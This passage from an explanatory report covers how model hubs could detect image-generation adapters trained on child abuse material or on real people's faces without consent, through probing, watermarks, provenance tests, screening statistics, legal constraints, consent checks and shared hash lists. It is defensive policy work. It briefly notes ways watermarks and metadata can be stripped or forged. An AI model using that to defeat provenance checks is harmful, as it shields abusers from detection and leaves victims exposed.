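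The team also tested probing on adapters that actually specialised in CSAM, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The method identified all of them: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for Flux. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for Flux. The samples are small, and a detector that misses 15% of such files would still catch all 18 Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters about once in twenty attempts.

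Suriyakumar and colleagues limit their claim to adapters trained directly on the harmful material. The method doesn't address two lawful adapters that produce abuse imagery only when combined.

### Looking for one person

Yuan and colleagues test whether an adapter has learned a particular person, using about ten reference pictures. They add noise to each picture and measure how well the model removes it, with and without the adapter. If the adapter improves the result much more for these pictures than for unrelated ones, it has probably learned the person. The prompt has little influence late in denoising, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger word.

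The method was right 94% of the time on 174 celebrity LoRAs from Civitai. It missed about 7% of the matching subjects. Many errors across the whole study involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film. In a controlled test on 50 celebrities, it reached 92%, while six methods that generated pictures and then classified them reached 51% to 75%. Those methods had to find a prompt that brought out the subject, then recognise a synthetic face with software trained on photographs.

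*NAMESAKES* (2026) shows that image models reproduce some people's faces when given their names, but invent plausible faces for unfamiliar names. So if a moderator enters a person's name and gets a portrait, that doesn't show that the model can reproduce the person's face, and comparing the portrait with reference pictures is a better test.

If the colleague reports "Test model" and supplies ten photographs, the test takes about eight minutes. Searching 100,000 adapters for her would take one machine roughly 560 days. If the hub had already measured each adapter against the unrelated pictures, the search would take about 63 days. That is feasible for a company with many machines, but expensive to repeat for everyone who asks.

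### The AI Forensics prototype

An image editor needs a different test because the user supplies the face. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), which followed AI Forensics' audit of Hugging Face, describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to undress someone in a photograph. Face-recognition software checks whether the person in the output still resembles the person in the input, and a separate detector looks for exposed body parts or sexual content. The result counts only if both checks are positive.

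Both checks depend on somewhat arbitrary choices. The operator must decide how similar two faces have to be, and a nudity detector can miss a sexualised picture of someone who is dressed. The prototype also can't recognise a celebrity whose face came from the model instead of an uploaded photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition, though few requests in their group's decoy experiment concerned public figures. They call the approach a reasonable first filter. In August 2026 it found multiple Spaces that could undress people, but they don't report how many it missed or wrongly flagged.

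The finding about access matters more than the detector, which uses ordinary parts. Of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces, 83% used Gradio, a framework for building small AI applications. Applications built with Gradio normally have an interface that other programs can call, so a tester can send them pictures automatically. This weakens the argument that Spaces are too varied to check. About nine of the 55 would still need another method, and less popular Spaces may differ. Hugging Face would also have to repeat the test, because an author can change a Space after it passes.

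A tester can use an invented face to test an editor, but not to test "Test model", which generates a real woman's face. Checking whether it can produce nudes of her would mean making them. Under a rule like Civitai's, the hub doesn't need to run that check, because a clothed portrait that matches her photograph is enough to establish a violation.

### From the picture back to the adapter

The colleague starts with a picture but no adapter file. The easiest evidence to check is any data the generator saved in the picture. Many programs record the prompt, the settings and the names or hashes of the adapters, which could lead her to "Test model". But anybody can delete or falsify this data, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

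Content credentials are a more formal version. The open standard C2PA records where a picture came from and how people edited it, and a digital signature reveals whether someone has altered the record. The signature doesn't help if the record is missing, and Kale and colleagues warn that offenders already strip metadata and other identifying marks. Credentials suit a hub's own generator, which can sign everything it makes, but someone making fake nudes with a model at home has no reason to sign them.

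#### Watermarks in adapters

A watermark hides a message in an image's pixels. *AquaLoRA* (2024) merged one into a model's weights so that the model's images would contain it. Later methods protect individual adapters. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) trains the watermark together with the adapter, while *LoRAGuard* (2025) can train it separately and merge it into other adapters. *LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the watermark separately, as a LoRA that adds a 48-bit message, and the creator combines this LoRA with each adapter before publishing. The watermark LoRA is trained only once, which takes 4.8 hours, and attaching it to an adapter takes about two minutes.

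The following results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 unless the table says otherwise.

| Condition | Bits that LoRA-Key recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| Unedited picture | 98.2% |
| Average after eight edits, including blur, noise and compression | 97.9% |
| Five adapters combined | 94.4% |
| Base model replaced by a fine-tuned version, Realistic Vision | 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, after edits | 91.9% |

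Random guessing would recover half the bits. To keep false matches below one in a million, at least 41 of the 48 bits (85%) must be right. The averages are all above that, but about 13% of edited pictures on Stable Diffusion XL fell below it. AuthenLoRA recovered 92.2% of bits after the same edits. Stable Signature, an older method that marks the base model, fell to 56% with added noise, little better than guessing. Of the two newer papers, *AuthenLoRA* reports that joint training works better than attaching a separate watermark, while *LoRA-Key* reports better results from a separate one. Each team chose the alternatives it tested its own method against.

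These methods protect creators who want people to recognise their work. The man who made "Test model" doesn't want his work recognised and won't add a watermark. A hub that trains adapters for its users could add a watermark to every file, but with LoRA-Key, a different message for each account would take nearly five hours of training per account. A single message for the whole hub would take far less training, but would only show which hub trained the adapter.

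Kale and colleagues add that watermarks can fail when somebody regenerates part of a picture, and that the watermarks hardest to remove tend to be easier to copy onto other pictures. A forged watermark could implicate an innocent creator. False matches also become more likely as a picture is compared with more watermarks. With 10,000 registered watermarks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, the chance of a false match is about 1%.

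#### Tracing a service instead of a file

An investigator without data or a watermark may still be able to tell whether an online service has altered its model. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) request 1,000 pictures from the service using one prompt. They estimate each picture's local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways similar pictures vary, and compare the distribution of these estimates with that of the base model.

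With prompts related to what an adapter had learned, the method distinguished the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.5 from most of five LoRAs, with an AUROC of 1.000. At the chosen threshold, it misclassified the adapter trained on food as the base model. It was worse at distinguishing adapted versions of Stable Diffusion from unrelated models, with an AUROC of 0.855.

This method could help a regulator who suspects that a nudification site is lying about its model. It doesn't help the colleague, who has only one picture, and it can't identify the adapter. It also takes a lot of computing. The team generated 2,100 sets of 1,000 base-model pictures for comparison.

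### A screening example

Accuracy figures are misleading without knowing how common the target is. Take a hypothetical detector for likeness adapters with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of them, and 99% specificity, meaning that it clears 99% of everything else. It screens 100,000 uploads. The share of its flags that are right is

p × 0.95 / [p × 0.95 + (1 − p) × 0.01]

where p is the share of uploads that are likeness adapters.

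| Likeness adapters among uploads | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,250 | 850 | 750 | 94% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 250 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 475 | 995 | 25 | 32% |

The top row is close to the share of Civitai's catalogue that likeness adapters made up before the site banned them. A hub that permits these adapters and only wants to label them could rely on this detector fairly safely. If a ban works and most people stop uploading them, deleting everything the same detector flags would wrongly remove about two other adapters for every likeness adapter.

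Human review therefore matters more the better a rule works. At five minutes a file, one person would need about three working weeks to review the 1,470 flags in the bottom row. That is manageable if five minutes is enough to decide, but a reviewer looking at "Test model" sees an unfamiliar woman and can't tell whether she is a real person. The hub could hold back a flagged file and ask the uploader for proof of consent, which would delay an honest uploader's file but not keep it off the hub.

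A second test can reduce false flags, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Africa and colleagues found that combining evidence from the weights with evidence from probing improved accuracy. Reading the weights first and probing only the flagged files would save computing, but probing then couldn't catch any file the first test missed.

A much larger share of flags would be false for CSAM-specialised adapters, which should be far rarer. If 100,000 uploads included ten, a detector that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false flags. At the 4.2% rate that Suriyakumar and colleagues found for ordinary Flux adapters, it would produce about 4,200.

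### Testing for AI-generated CSAM

Reviewers can't resolve those flags by generating an image. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that in the United States even an unsuccessful attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful, whatever the purpose. According to Kale and colleagues, reporting hotlines may hold CSAM and train detectors on it, but they may not generate it to test a model. Only law enforcement is allowed to do that, and police forces may lack the money or expertise. Developers and hubs can generally obtain hashes of known CSAM but not the material itself.

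The same restrictions rule out some other methods. Yuan and colleagues' test needs reference pictures, and Cheung and colleagues' test would require asking a suspected service for a thousand illegal images. A hub can still use weight analysis, probing, the uploader's history and any information on the page. Africa and colleagues' method has been tested only on harmless substitutes, so a hub should treat its flags as a reason to hold a file and refer it to an authorised body, not as proof of a crime.

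### Proof of consent and the cost of face matching

A signed form would be easy to fake, so a hub that wants proof of the colleague's consent could instead send her a link and ask for a short live video. The hub could then generate a clothed portrait with the adapter and compare the two faces to confirm that she is the person it depicts. The video wouldn't show whether someone pressured her into making it, and she would also need a way to withdraw her consent.

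This comparison involves one face and one file, and the hub can delete the measurements afterwards. Searching every upload for people who haven't consented is much more intrusive, because the hub would need a permanent database of their faces. To be protected, private women would have to give their photographs to a site that also hosts pornography, and a leak would expose them.

EU data protection law gives special protection to face measurements used to identify someone, and companies usually need explicit consent to process them. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting face geometry, and lets people sue companies that don't. A woman who asks a hub to look for files that depict her can consent for herself, but the hub would also have to measure the faces of other people who haven't consented. The safest design would therefore compare her photographs only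 with files that she or a moderator has already identified.

### A hash list for several hubs

Once one hub has established that "Test model" depicts the colleague without her consent, other hubs shouldn't have to repeat the work. A shared list of hashes would let them block exact copies automatically. Such a list would need hubs to agree on consistent policies for identifying and removing harmful models, which Kale and colleagues want them to do.

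Each entry in a shared list of removed files would have to state why a hub removed the file. Hugging Face allows portrait adapters made with the subject's consent but Civitai bans them, so a list of everything Civitai deleted would be too broad for Hugging Face. The hubs would also have to use the same hash function on the same part of the file, and add an approximate fingerprint if researchers can develop a reliable one. Uploaders would need a way to appeal, because one hub's mistake would otherwise block a file on every hub that uses the list.

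The list should also stay private. People can't tell what a file contains from its hash alone, but archives and download sites often let users search by hash, so a public list could help people find the worst adapters. Kale and colleagues note that finding CSAM-specialised models may mean visiting sites dedicated to child abuse, which is legally dangerous and distressing for researchers. A hotline or an organisation like Thorn is better placed to run that part of the list. For adapters that depict adults, the hubs could start with the files they have already removed, whose hashes they can compute without collecting anything new.
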